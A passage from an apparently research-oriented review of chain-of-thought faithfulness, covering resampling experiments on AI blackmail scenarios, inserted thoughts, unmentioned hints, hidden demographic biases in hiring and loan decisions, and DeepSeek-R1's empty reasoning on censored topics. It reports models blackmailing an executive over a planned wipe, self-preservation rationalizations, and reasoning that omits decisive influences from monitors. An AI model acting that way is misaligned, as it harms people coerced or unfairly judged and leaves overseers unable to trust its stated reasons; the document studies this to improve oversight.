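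Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. They also barely affected the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 once the idea was gone from the rest of the trace. In a yes-or-no decision close to an even split, a divergence of that size means a shift of only two to four percentage points. Adding more self-preservation statements to the traces also had almost no effect.

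Sentences that made a plan, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten to reveal the affair, mattered more than statements about survival. This difference appeared only when the researchers removed sentences repeatedly. When they removed each sentence once, every category seemed about equally important, presumably because the models often recreated the removed content. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalizations than causes, and that the decision to blackmail comes from noticing leverage and making plans.

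The way the scores are measured probably explains part of the difference between plans and self-preservation. A trace can hardly end in a threat once every plan to threaten Johnson has disappeared from it, but it can easily do so without any remark about survival. The high score for plans is therefore less informative than the low score for self-preservation.

But the low score applies to sentences about survival, and not necessarily to survival as a motive. When "My primary goal is survival" is removed, the prompt still contains the deadline, the planned wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for Alex's ability to pursue its goals. The model can respond to these without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and caution that their method cannot detect the model's internal representations, but they still consider the result evidence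 that self-preservation matters little here.

The study suggests that a sentence missing from a model's reasoning doesn't always matter. The four models behaved almost the same with or without sentences about their survival, yet an evaluator might have suspected a fifth model of hiding a motive if it had blackmailed Johnson without ever mentioning its survival. Similarly, the release agent might approve the same releases even if it wrote about users every time.

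### Inserting a thought that the model did not write

The opposite experiment is to add a thought and check whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They did the same with traces of what they call whistleblowing, in which a model exposed Johnson's affair to other people.

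The researchers compared four sources for the inserted sentences. Three were off-policy: sentences written by hand, sentences from another model's traces, and sentences from the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they stopped a trace at the chosen point, let the model write many possible next sentences, and kept those that happened to express the intended meaning.

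The off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision, with most of the changes close to zero. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely. The researchers also checked how the text changed right after each insertion. This table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored, meaning that it carried on with its previous line of thought:

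| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. But their immediate reactions differed much less than their final decisions. Models changed their plan right after 62 to 65 percent of the off-policy insertions and 67 percent of the on-policy ones. They must often have reacted to an off-policy doubt and then gone back to blackmail. An evaluator who inserts a thought and reads only the next few sentences could therefore overestimate its effect.

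The math results partly reverse this pattern. Models ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a doubt about a strategy does. On-policy text may therefore have an advantage only for certain kinds of decisions.

A model works only from the text so far, so a resampled sentence would have exactly the same effect if a researcher typed it in. The handwritten and resampled sentences differ in their wording. One of the handwritten sentences, "But wait, is this really the right approach?", could appear almost anywhere. One of the resampled sentences was "However, that's speculative", which the model wrote in response to its own idea that Johnson's lover might have his passcode. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model treats off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant"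 and corrects for it.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize inserted text. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted reasoning that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35 percent of these insertions and never flagged its own text as inserted.

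Claude also returned to its original preference in 49 percent of cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the insertion when asked. So a model can reject an inserted thought without any sign that it noticed something odd. Outsiders cannot prefill Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers imitated a reasoning block in its visible reply. Its actual reasoning might respond differently.

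Wang and colleagues found that when another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models became more likely to identify it, but not consistently more likely to reject it. Rejection depended mostly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. Some inserted thoughts may therefore fail because the model is strongly disposed to do something else, and an evaluator would want to know about that disposition.

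In another experiment, researchers replaced one sentence in a model's math reasoning with "I'm a pirate!" and told the model that someone might have tampered with its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 42 percent of cases and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in about 1 percent. When the researchers only paraphrased a sentence, both models did about as well as chance at finding it. Careful wording can apparently keep some models from noticing an inserted sentence, but they may still find it irrelevant.

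These results mean that forced continuation is more informative when the agent uses the inserted sentence than when it ignores it. If the release agent works through an inserted question about users and holds the release, the evaluator learns that it can use the consideration, even though it didn't write the question. If the agent ignores the question, it may give users no weight, or the question may not fit its reasoning. Investigators face the same ambiguity when they prefill statements while replaying a real incident, as Anthropic did after the Mythos 5 package incident.

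To reduce this ambiguity, the evaluator could insert an equally foreign control question on a neutral subject, such as "What happens to the build server if the update fails?" If the agent pursues that question but drops the one about users, poor fit is a less convincing explanation. Repeating both insertions at several points in the trace would also help, since the agent might take up a question about users more readily right after the test results than in the middle of a paragraph about version numbers.

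### Hints that influence an answer without appearing in the trace

Much of the evidence that models leave influences out of their written reasoning comes from planted hints. Researchers add a hint pointing to a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then check whether models that switch to that answer mention the hint. When Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, the hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

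In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of hint, including an expert's opinion, code from an automatic grader and information from an answer key that the model was not supposed to have. Of the traces in which a model used a hint, often fewer than 20 percent disclosed it. This rate probably depends on how the hints are worded. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six types but stated some of them more explicitly, and cautions that this may make models follow and mention hints more often.

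These experiments show that a trace leaves something out, but not how the hint affected the reasoning it does contain. A model could decide on the hinted answer immediately and then make up a justification. Or the hint could influence many small choices along the way, such as which fact the model recalls or whether it goes back to check a step.

Macar and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with transplant resampling. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, answer exam questions from the MMLU collection 100 times with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without one. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

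They then cut each trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Because the prompt no longer mentioned the professor, any increase in how often the model gave the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted text.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text grew longer. Usually the increase was gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. The model did not immediately spot a mistake and change course, as it might have if the hinted reasoning had been obviously bad. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that a monitor may not find any one sentence that amounts to a lie.

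The word "Wait" also appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint. Reasoning models often use this word when they stop to question a step, so the hint seems to have removed some of the model's reconsideration along with the mention of the professor. Hinted traces still contain the word, so the omission is visible only when comparing many traces with and without the hint.

The drop in "Wait" doesn't necessarily mean the model avoided doubts that would have led it away from the hinted answer. A person who has heard a professor's opinion may reasonably feel less need to double-check. The count also covers only one word, and the model could have questioned a step without using it.

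The gradual increase also has another explanation. The researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and each sentence in a trace brings the reasoning closer to its conclusion. Transplanting more and more of a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would therefore also make that answer more likely. To show that the gradual increase is specific to hints, the researchers would need to compare the two kinds of trace.

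In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) acknowledge that their follow-up also lacks this control. They compared two kinds of misleading sentence, a made-up clinical finding and a bare statement that a certain answer was correct. For each kind, they selected 20 traces from the same small model in which it gave the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence and sampled 30 answers from each cut.

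The model typically reached a 50 percent chance of giving the wrong answer about a third of the way through the trace with a false finding, and almost three-quarters of the way through with a bare statement. The late rise could partly reflect traces settling on an answer near their end. But that explains the difference between the two kinds of sentence less well, since both sets of traces came from the same model and ended in wrong answers.

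In these medical questions, most traces mentioned the misleading sentence. Across three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2 to 19 percent of traces omitted it, compared with 10 to 93 percent of final replies. Low disclosure is therefore not a general property of reasoning traces, and an evaluator can't assume that the baseline rate for one set of hints applies to another.

### Does the hint ever come up?

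Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A trace is a short summary of a huge computation, they argue, so it may be incomplete without being misleading. To distinguish the two, they sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of the n traces that gave the hinted answer mentioned it, this chance is:

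faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. When the hint came from a professor, the result for the small model Gemma-3-4B was close to 90 percent with 16 traces. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares marking an answer, drawing more traces made little difference for the three small models tested.

The professor may therefore be missing from one trace by chance, but there must be a more systematic reason why the metadata almost never comes up. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, unlike metadata, as worth acknowledging.

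They also take the steady growth with k as evidence that the traces were merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention grows with k if the model ever mentions the hint, whatever the reason it usually omits it. The chance of at least one grader error grows in the same way. A grader that wrongly reported a mention in 10 percent of traces without one would report at least one mention in 81 percent of sets of 16 such traces. Their grader was poor, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. The flat results for metadata suggest that it did not report false mentions everywhere, but the figure for the professor could be too high.

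They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint, c a trace that the model wrote for it, and c_h a trace that it wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of:

p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

This works like a transplant of the whole trace. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all the small models and on all three question sets. Some traces also worked by making the other options less likely. The reasoning may have skipped steps that would have supported those options, and a monitor would have nothing to flag in that omission either. For the metadata hint, most of the effect bypassed the text, so the model would have tended to give the hinted answer whatever it wrote.

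### When readers try to pick out the important steps

An evaluator could avoid the cost of resampling if a person or a language model could read a trace and see which sentences mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on math problems. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

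V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from text s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model also writes step a. The researchers estimated both from 50 continuations at each step and called a step consequential if they were 95 percent confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Reading a reasoning trace is not enough to tell which steps affect the answer. In one geometry solution, two steps both look like ordinary self-checking. The first was about a possible error in setting up the problem, and it had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second was about whether the error was in the coordinates of one point, and it raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent.

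Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did slightly better than chance. The best score was about a ninth of what a perfect judge could have achieved given the noise in the measurements. Models that the researchers trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the solution was wrong and 10 to 20 percent when it was correct.

If judges can't tell which sentences in a trace mattered, they are unlikely to be better at estimating the effect of a missing one. A judge who notices that the release agent's trace never mentions users might conclude that mentioning them would have changed what the agent did, but that would be a guess. Du and colleagues tested only math problems in this part of their work, and almost all the steps in those traces had little effect, which makes the few that mattered hard to find. A short trace about a release might be easier to judge.

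They also studied how a hint changes the importance of every other sentence. They gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, with or without a hint suggesting the opposite. At least one step was consequential in 58 percent of the traces without the hint, but in only 15 percent of those with it. In one example, the model was almost certain at every point in the trace to give the suggested answer.

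The two experiments test different things, which is why this result seems to contradict the gradual build-up in *Thought Branches*. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they resampled, so the answer was often settled before the model wrote anything, and no sentence could change it much. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, which made the answer uncertain again and showed how much the reasoning text could affect it on its own. A hint can fix an answer in advance and also bias the reasoning enough to shift the answer of a model that never saw the hint.

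The experiments in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* suggest the same thing. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced text that models had written after apparently settling on an answer internally. If the release agent has effectively decided to approve before its first sentence, adding a sentence about users to its trace may have no effect, and the fact that the trace doesn't mention them is little evidence of why it approved.

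Du and colleagues also criticize the importance measures in *Thought Anchors*. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a sentence changed the distribution of answers but not in which direction, and shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when a model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point, because very few of the resampled sentences differ from the original. But advantage has a limitation too, because a necessary step gets an advantage of zero if the model is certain to carry it out sooner or later, even though the answer depends on it.

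### Applying these methods to what is missing

All these measures compare a sentence with what else the model might have written at that point. If the release agent never thinks about users, its alternatives to a sentence about build times will be sentences about version numbers and test results. It may approve the release 95 percent of the time whichever of these it writes. Every sentence in the trace then has an importance close to zero, even if one sentence about users would have reversed the decision. Low scores throughout a trace are therefore no evidence that it includes every important consideration.

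If the consideration does appear in some continuations, an evaluator can ask what keeps it out of the others. Bogdan and Macar suggest that researchers who want to explain an omission should first ask why a model says anything at all. *Thought Anchors* includes a version of the importance measure that suits this purpose. It estimates how a sentence Sᵢ affects the chance that a later thought F will appear:

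importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ stays) − P(F appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

A negative score means that the sentence makes the later thought less likely. Suppose the agent mentions users in 12 percent of continuations after writing "This is a routine update", and in 30 percent when it writes something different there. The score for that sentence is −0.18. But if the agent mentions users in none of the continuations, every sentence scores zero.

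On-policy insertion has the same limit. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 300 samples to be reasonably sure of getting a sentence that the agent would write once in 100. The evaluator can then generate many continuations from that sentence and see whether the agent holds the release more often. If the agent never raises the thought, there is no on-policy sentence to insert. Borrowing a sentence that the same agent wrote in a comparison condition may not solve this, because in the blackmail scenario, models ignored sentences taken from their own traces in other contexts at least as often as handwritten ones.

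Transplant resampling is easier to adapt, because it was designed for an influence that the trace doesn't mention. The method compares how the model continues the same text under two prompts, so the evaluator doesn't have to find or write a sentence about the missing consideration. Macar and colleagues counted answers, but an evaluator can count mentions of the consideration instead.

Suppose the release agent mentions users in 20 percent of traces when its prompt says that no human will review the release, and almost never when the prompt mentions a reviewer. The evaluator takes traces written with the reviewer prompt, cuts them after each sentence, and has the agent continue each transplanted portion under the prompt without a reviewer. If the agent still mentions users in about 20 percent of continuations after ten transplanted sentences, those sentences have not suppressed the subject,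 and the omission depends on the reviewer remaining in the prompt. If the rate drops to zero after two sentences, those two are enough to keep the agent from mentioning users even when the prompt no longer includes the reviewer.

This experiment needs the control that the hint studies lacked. Even without a reviewer, the agent sometimes fails to mention users, and it may also steer away from the subject as those traces go on. The evaluator should cut and continue these traces in the same way, then compare them with the traces produced with a reviewer.

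The transplant can also run in the opposite direction. The evaluator takes traces in which the agent has just started to discuss users under the prompt with no reviewer, and places them under the prompt that mentions a reviewer. The sentence about users still fits the text before it because the evaluator moves the whole prefix. If the agent then drops the subject much more often than it does under the original prompt, mentioning a reviewer affects what the agent does with the thought as well as whether the thought comes up.

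## Hiring, loans and admissions: finding factors that decide but are never mentioned

In the hint experiments, the researchers knew which influence to look for because they had put it in the prompt. When a model screens job applicants without such a hint, its decision could depend on any detail in the résumé, including the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models the way economists test human employers. They submitted the same résumé under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, female or male candidate, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate.

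Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. This seemed to work in a simple test, where interview rates barely differed between groups. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

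The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For some models this is weak evidence, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much more, and in one setting it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found no mention of race or gender. With no mentions in 63 pairs, the zero-count formula gives an upper bound of 4.6 percent on the rate of mention in such pairs. In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, saying that her military IT skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the stated ground that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Someone who read only one of these traces would probably find it reasonable.

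Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They looked for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not.

### How the automated search works

The search takes a set of inputs, such as loan applications, and goes through four steps:

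1. Software sorts the inputs into ten groups with similar meanings, and the researchers take three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. For each factor, GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each input in two versions, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of these pairs for other differences that could affect the decision.
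4. The tested model decides on both versions, and a grader, GPT-5-mini, checks whether the reasoning cites the factor.

The researchers also run the model on the original inputs. If it cites a factor in more than 30 percent of the resulting traces, they drop the factor before testing it, since the model evidently doesn't leave it out.

The formal definition starts from the pairs in which the decision flipped. Let x be an input and x⁺ and x⁻ its versions with and without the factor. M is 1 if the model approves and 0 if it rejects. The flipped pairs form two sets:

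D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1}

Let V(x) be 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the factor as a justification, and 0 otherwise. The factor is an unverbalized bias if D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly in size and the model cites it in at most a share τ of the flipped pairs:

(1 / |D⁺ ∪ D⁻|) × Σ V(x) ≤ τ

The sum covers all flipped pairs and leaves out pairs with matching decisions, because those give no evidence that the factor influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues set τ at 0.3. Dismissing an applicant's religion as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but repeating it while summarizing the application doesn't.

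### Comparing decisions in pairs

To test whether the two sets differ in size, they use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose a model decides on 200 loan applications, each with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion:

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 120 | 21 |
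| Rejected with the sentence | 9 | 50 |

If the sentence made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction. The test therefore uses only the 21 flips in favor of the sentence (b) and the 9 against it (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (21 − 9)² / (21 + 9) = 4.8

A value this high would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The effect size is the difference in approval rates, (21 − 9)/200, or 6 percentage points.

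A 3 percent chance is usually low enough when testing one factor, but not when testing many. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 factors reached the statistical test. If none of them had any influence, about four would still pass at the usual 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of factors, so here each needs a p-value below 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. The example above would fail, but with 2,000 applications and the same proportions, χ² would be 48 and the factor would pass easily.

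Testing every factor on every input would be expensive, so the researchers start with 200 inputs and double the sample at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly creates more chances for a false positive. They compensate with the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials, which demands much stronger evidence early on:

αₛ = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √tₛ)]

Here αₛ is the p-value a factor needs at stage s, tₛ is the share of the inputs used so far, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant z is the score for the final threshold, about 3.43 for a threshold of 0.0006. Halfway through the inputs, a factor would need a p-value of about one in a million to stop early.

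A second rule applies once a factor has produced at least 25 flipped pairs. The researchers then use a simulation to estimate the factor's chance of eventually reaching significance, and drop it if that chance is below 1 percent. Together, the two rules cut the total cost by about a third. A dropped factor may still have a small effect, so its absence from the results doesn't show that it has no influence on the model's decisions.

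### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models screened 1,336 real résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Each factor that stayed in until the end was tested on 766 to 2,500 inputs.

The search found 52 unverbalized biases, counting each combination of factor, model and task separately. Their effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are some of them:

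| Task | Model | Version favored | Effect (points) | Flips in which the model cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish ability | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
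| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Only 35 of the 52 effects have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and so gives wider intervals than McNemar's test would imply.

In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian but called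 the income strong when it described him as African American.

These pairs don't prove that religion or ethnicity changed those particular decisions. The researchers sampled one response to each version at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run of identical text could have produced a different decision. The p-value for religion implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, of which about 220 favored the minority religion and 130 went the other way. Only the surplus of about 90 has to come from the sentence about religion, and chance could account for the rest. To attribute a particular flip to religion or ethnicity, an evaluator would have to resample both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

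All the demographic biases in six of the models favored women or minority groups, though the researchers left Grok out of this count. A separate study with altered résumés and interview transcripts found biases in the same direction, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, which cautions that they may be an overcorrection from training meant to remove bias. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest the same explanation but have no direct evidence for it. Karvonen and Marks ruled out the simpler explanation that the models were responding to language about diversity in a company's description, since the gaps remained when they deleted all of it.

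### Most factors did appear in the reasoning

For the six models other than Grok, the search began with 1,926 combinations of factor and model. The researchers dropped 1,554 of them, or 81 percent, because the model cited the factor too often. They dropped 875 based on ordinary traces and 679 because the citation rate exceeded 30 percent in flipped pairs. Of the remainder, 323 showed no significant effect and 49 were unverbalized biases. So these models usually cited the factors that o3 had proposed as possible influences. But not all 1,554 can be counted as honest disclosures of an influence, because the researchers never tested whether the first 875 changed any decisions.

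Whether a model mentions a factor depends on the task. In hiring decisions, English proficiency raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it 79 percent of the time. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B almost never mentioned it. An evaluator who used the rate of mentions in hiring as a baseline would conclude that something was suppressing the subject in loan decisions, but language skills may just be a more usual topic in assessments of job applicants.

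Models also differ in how often they mention a factor. One admissions factor was whether an applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority. Grok cited it in 67.5 percent of ordinary traces, for example by inferring from the name Shanice that the applicant would add diversity. GPT-4.1 cited it in 6 percent, although its decisions shifted by 2.6 points. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the bias operates identically in the two models, but they had dropped the factor for Grok before measuring its effect. The comparison therefore shows that a model can mention the factor, but not that GPT-4.1 used the same reasoning as Grok and left it out of its traces.

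Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make it more likely to mention these factors. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base, each had three unverbalized biases on the loan task, and each cited about 97 percent of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. In earlier work by Chua and Evans, however, reasoning models acknowledged planted cues in 59 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for ordinary models. A planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, may be easier to report than a preference acquired in training because it is stated in the prompt.

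### How a name changes the reasons that appear

Comparing paired decisions shows that a name matters, but not how it affects reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-8B and eight of the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. They chose résumés on which the model's recommendations were split, with an average of 46 percent of runs recommending an interview. They put each résumé under four names and generated 500 traces for each version.

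They then resampled each trace once from every sentence. A single continuation reveals very little about one sentence, so they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters with similar meanings and averaged within each cluster. Before clustering, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, so that the clusters would reflect reasons rather than identities. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the chance of an interview when the model writes one of its sentences:

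Effect(C) = average over sᵢ in C of [P(yes | s₁, …, sᵢ) − P(yes | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)]

On one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues think it leads the model to apply a lower standard, since an interview is not a job offer. On another résumé, a remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Some effects would be hard to guess from the text. "So maybe he's too senior" counted against one candidate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly helped four others.

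The researchers compared traces for Black women and white men, the two groups with the largest difference in interview rates. Clusters that favored an interview tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman (r = 0.25). The correlation is weak, explaining only about 6 percent of the variation, and there were exceptions. For example, the remark about speaking Spanish appeared more often for Black women even though it hurt their chances.

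A regression suggested that the kinds of sentences that appeared could account for 77.5 percent of the effect of the candidate's identity, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This figure may be too high because the regression doesn't use resampling, so a sentence that merely announces the decision would seem to account for the whole effect. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which almost always precedes a rejection but barely influences it.

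Still, the study suggests where to look for a factor that the reasoning doesn't cite. The name seems to change which ordinary reasons come up, so an evaluator may be able to detect its influence by comparing how often each reason appears across names. Similarly, if a reviewer's presence affects the release agent, the agent might mention passing tests more often as well as users less often.

### Limits of the search

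The search can find only factors that someone proposes. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gender bias every time but a preference for minority applicants only twice. As a positive control, they told Gemma 3 27B to always approve applicants with a certain attribute and never mention it. The search found 34 of 40 such secret biases and excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. But the researchers had chosen the planted factors from the search's earlier proposals, so the test shows only that the later steps work for strong biases. It doesn't measure how many factors o3 would fail to propose.

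Rewriting an input can also change more than the intended factor. To test the effect of an elite school, GPT-4.1-mini replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a community college associate degree, which changed the level of the degree as well as its prestige. Résumé length was impossible to isolate because longer résumés also described more achievements. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors, including nearly two-thirds of those for hiring. On a five-point scale, a human annotator's ratings were within one point of the automatic judge's for 80 percent of the pairs they both rated.

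Some confounded pairs apparently still got through. In the researchers' own example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan to relax on vacation, while the formal one wants to take his family. The preference for Spanish may also be a response to implied ethnicity and not just to language skills. In a follow-up with 200 pairs per language, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points across four models, while French and German had little effect, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

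The 30 percent threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change little, because only 8.2 percent of factors with flipped pairs had citation rates between 20 and 40 percent. Chance flips are a more serious problem because they lower the citation rate. For religion, the surplus of about 90 flips was only 26 percent of the total. If Claude had cited religion in all of those and in none of the chance flips, religion would still have counted as unverbalized. The actual rate was 12.4 percent, or about 44 pairs, so at least half of the surplus flips must have had no citation. This problem matters much less for factors that a model cited in only 1 or 2 percent of flips.

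The citation rate also depends on the grader. Two of the researchers labeled 100 traces by hand and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. GPT-5-mini's kappa against their joint judgment was 0.67, and it was right 84 percent of the time. It made errors in 10 percent of the cases they considered clear and in a third of those they considered uncertain.

Most of the grader's errors were finding citations that weren't there, for example by treating any mention of a loan's purpose as a reason for the decision. Such errors hide real unverbalized biases, and they caused all six misses in the planted test. The grader can also miss a real citation by failing to recognize a proxy, such as an activity associated with a particular group. The researchers are not entirely consistent about what counts as a citation. Their definition includes dismissing a factor, but they later describe the grader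 as oversensitive for counting a case where Grok calls an applicant's heritage irrelevant to a loan.

### Influence without evidence of concealment

The method can find a bias that influences decisions without being mentioned, but it cannot show that the model is hiding it. Arcuschin and colleagues say the omission undermines oversight whether or not it is deliberate. *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, describes the model as strongly suppressing the behavior, but also says it is unclear whether the model "knows" it is biased. A model can screen a résumé, like approving a release, without writing out steps, so its stated reasons may come after the decision.

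Karvonen and Marks found that the influence passes through the model's internal representations of race and gender. In four open-weight models, they averaged the activations for inputs about each demographic group and took the difference to get a direction associated with race or gender. They then shifted the activations to the midpoint along that direction while the model processed new résumés. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and never left more than 2.5. The models therefore represented the candidate's identity and used it, so the gaps are unlikely to be an accident of wording. This doesn't show that the models also represented an aim to keep quiet about race. In exploratory work, the researchers saw hints that models suppress demographic reasoning before it reaches the text, but warned that they had tested few models and might have picked out favorable patterns.

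Arcuschin and colleagues also deliberately induced concealment. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an old chat model, whether it agreed with various political statements. When they told it to answer as a radical Republican, its agreement rate rose by 32 points, and it cited this identity in 48 percent of cases. When they also told it to hide the identity, agreement rose by 39 points and the citations disappeared. The search labeled the second result an unverbalized bias, the same label it gave Claude's preference for minority religions, which nobody had told Claude to hide.

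To test for concealment in hiring, an evaluator would have to vary the apparent consequences of mentioning race. Karvonen and Marks warned against discrimination in all their prompts, so citing race as a reason would have shown that the model had disobeyed. The evaluator could remove that warning, or state that nobody will read the reasoning, and sample again. If the model began to cite race while its decisions stayed the same, the earlier omission would look more like a response to the warning or the audience than a simple failure to report what influenced the decision.

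## DeepSeek-R1 and censored topics: absence known to come from training

The hiring experiments found factors that influenced the models' decisions without being mentioned, but could not show why the models left them out. Researchers understand another omission much better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 and several "distilled" models, smaller open models it had trained on R1's output. When asked about Taiwan's independence movement or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often open and close their reasoning without writing anything in it, then refuse to answer or repeat the Chinese government's position. DeepSeek noted that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries".

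The empty reasoning still appears when people download these models and run them without DeepSeek's servers. It must therefore come from what the models learned in training, not from a filter on the company's website.

### How often the reasoning is empty

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave distilled models of three sizes 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. These are the results for the two larger models:

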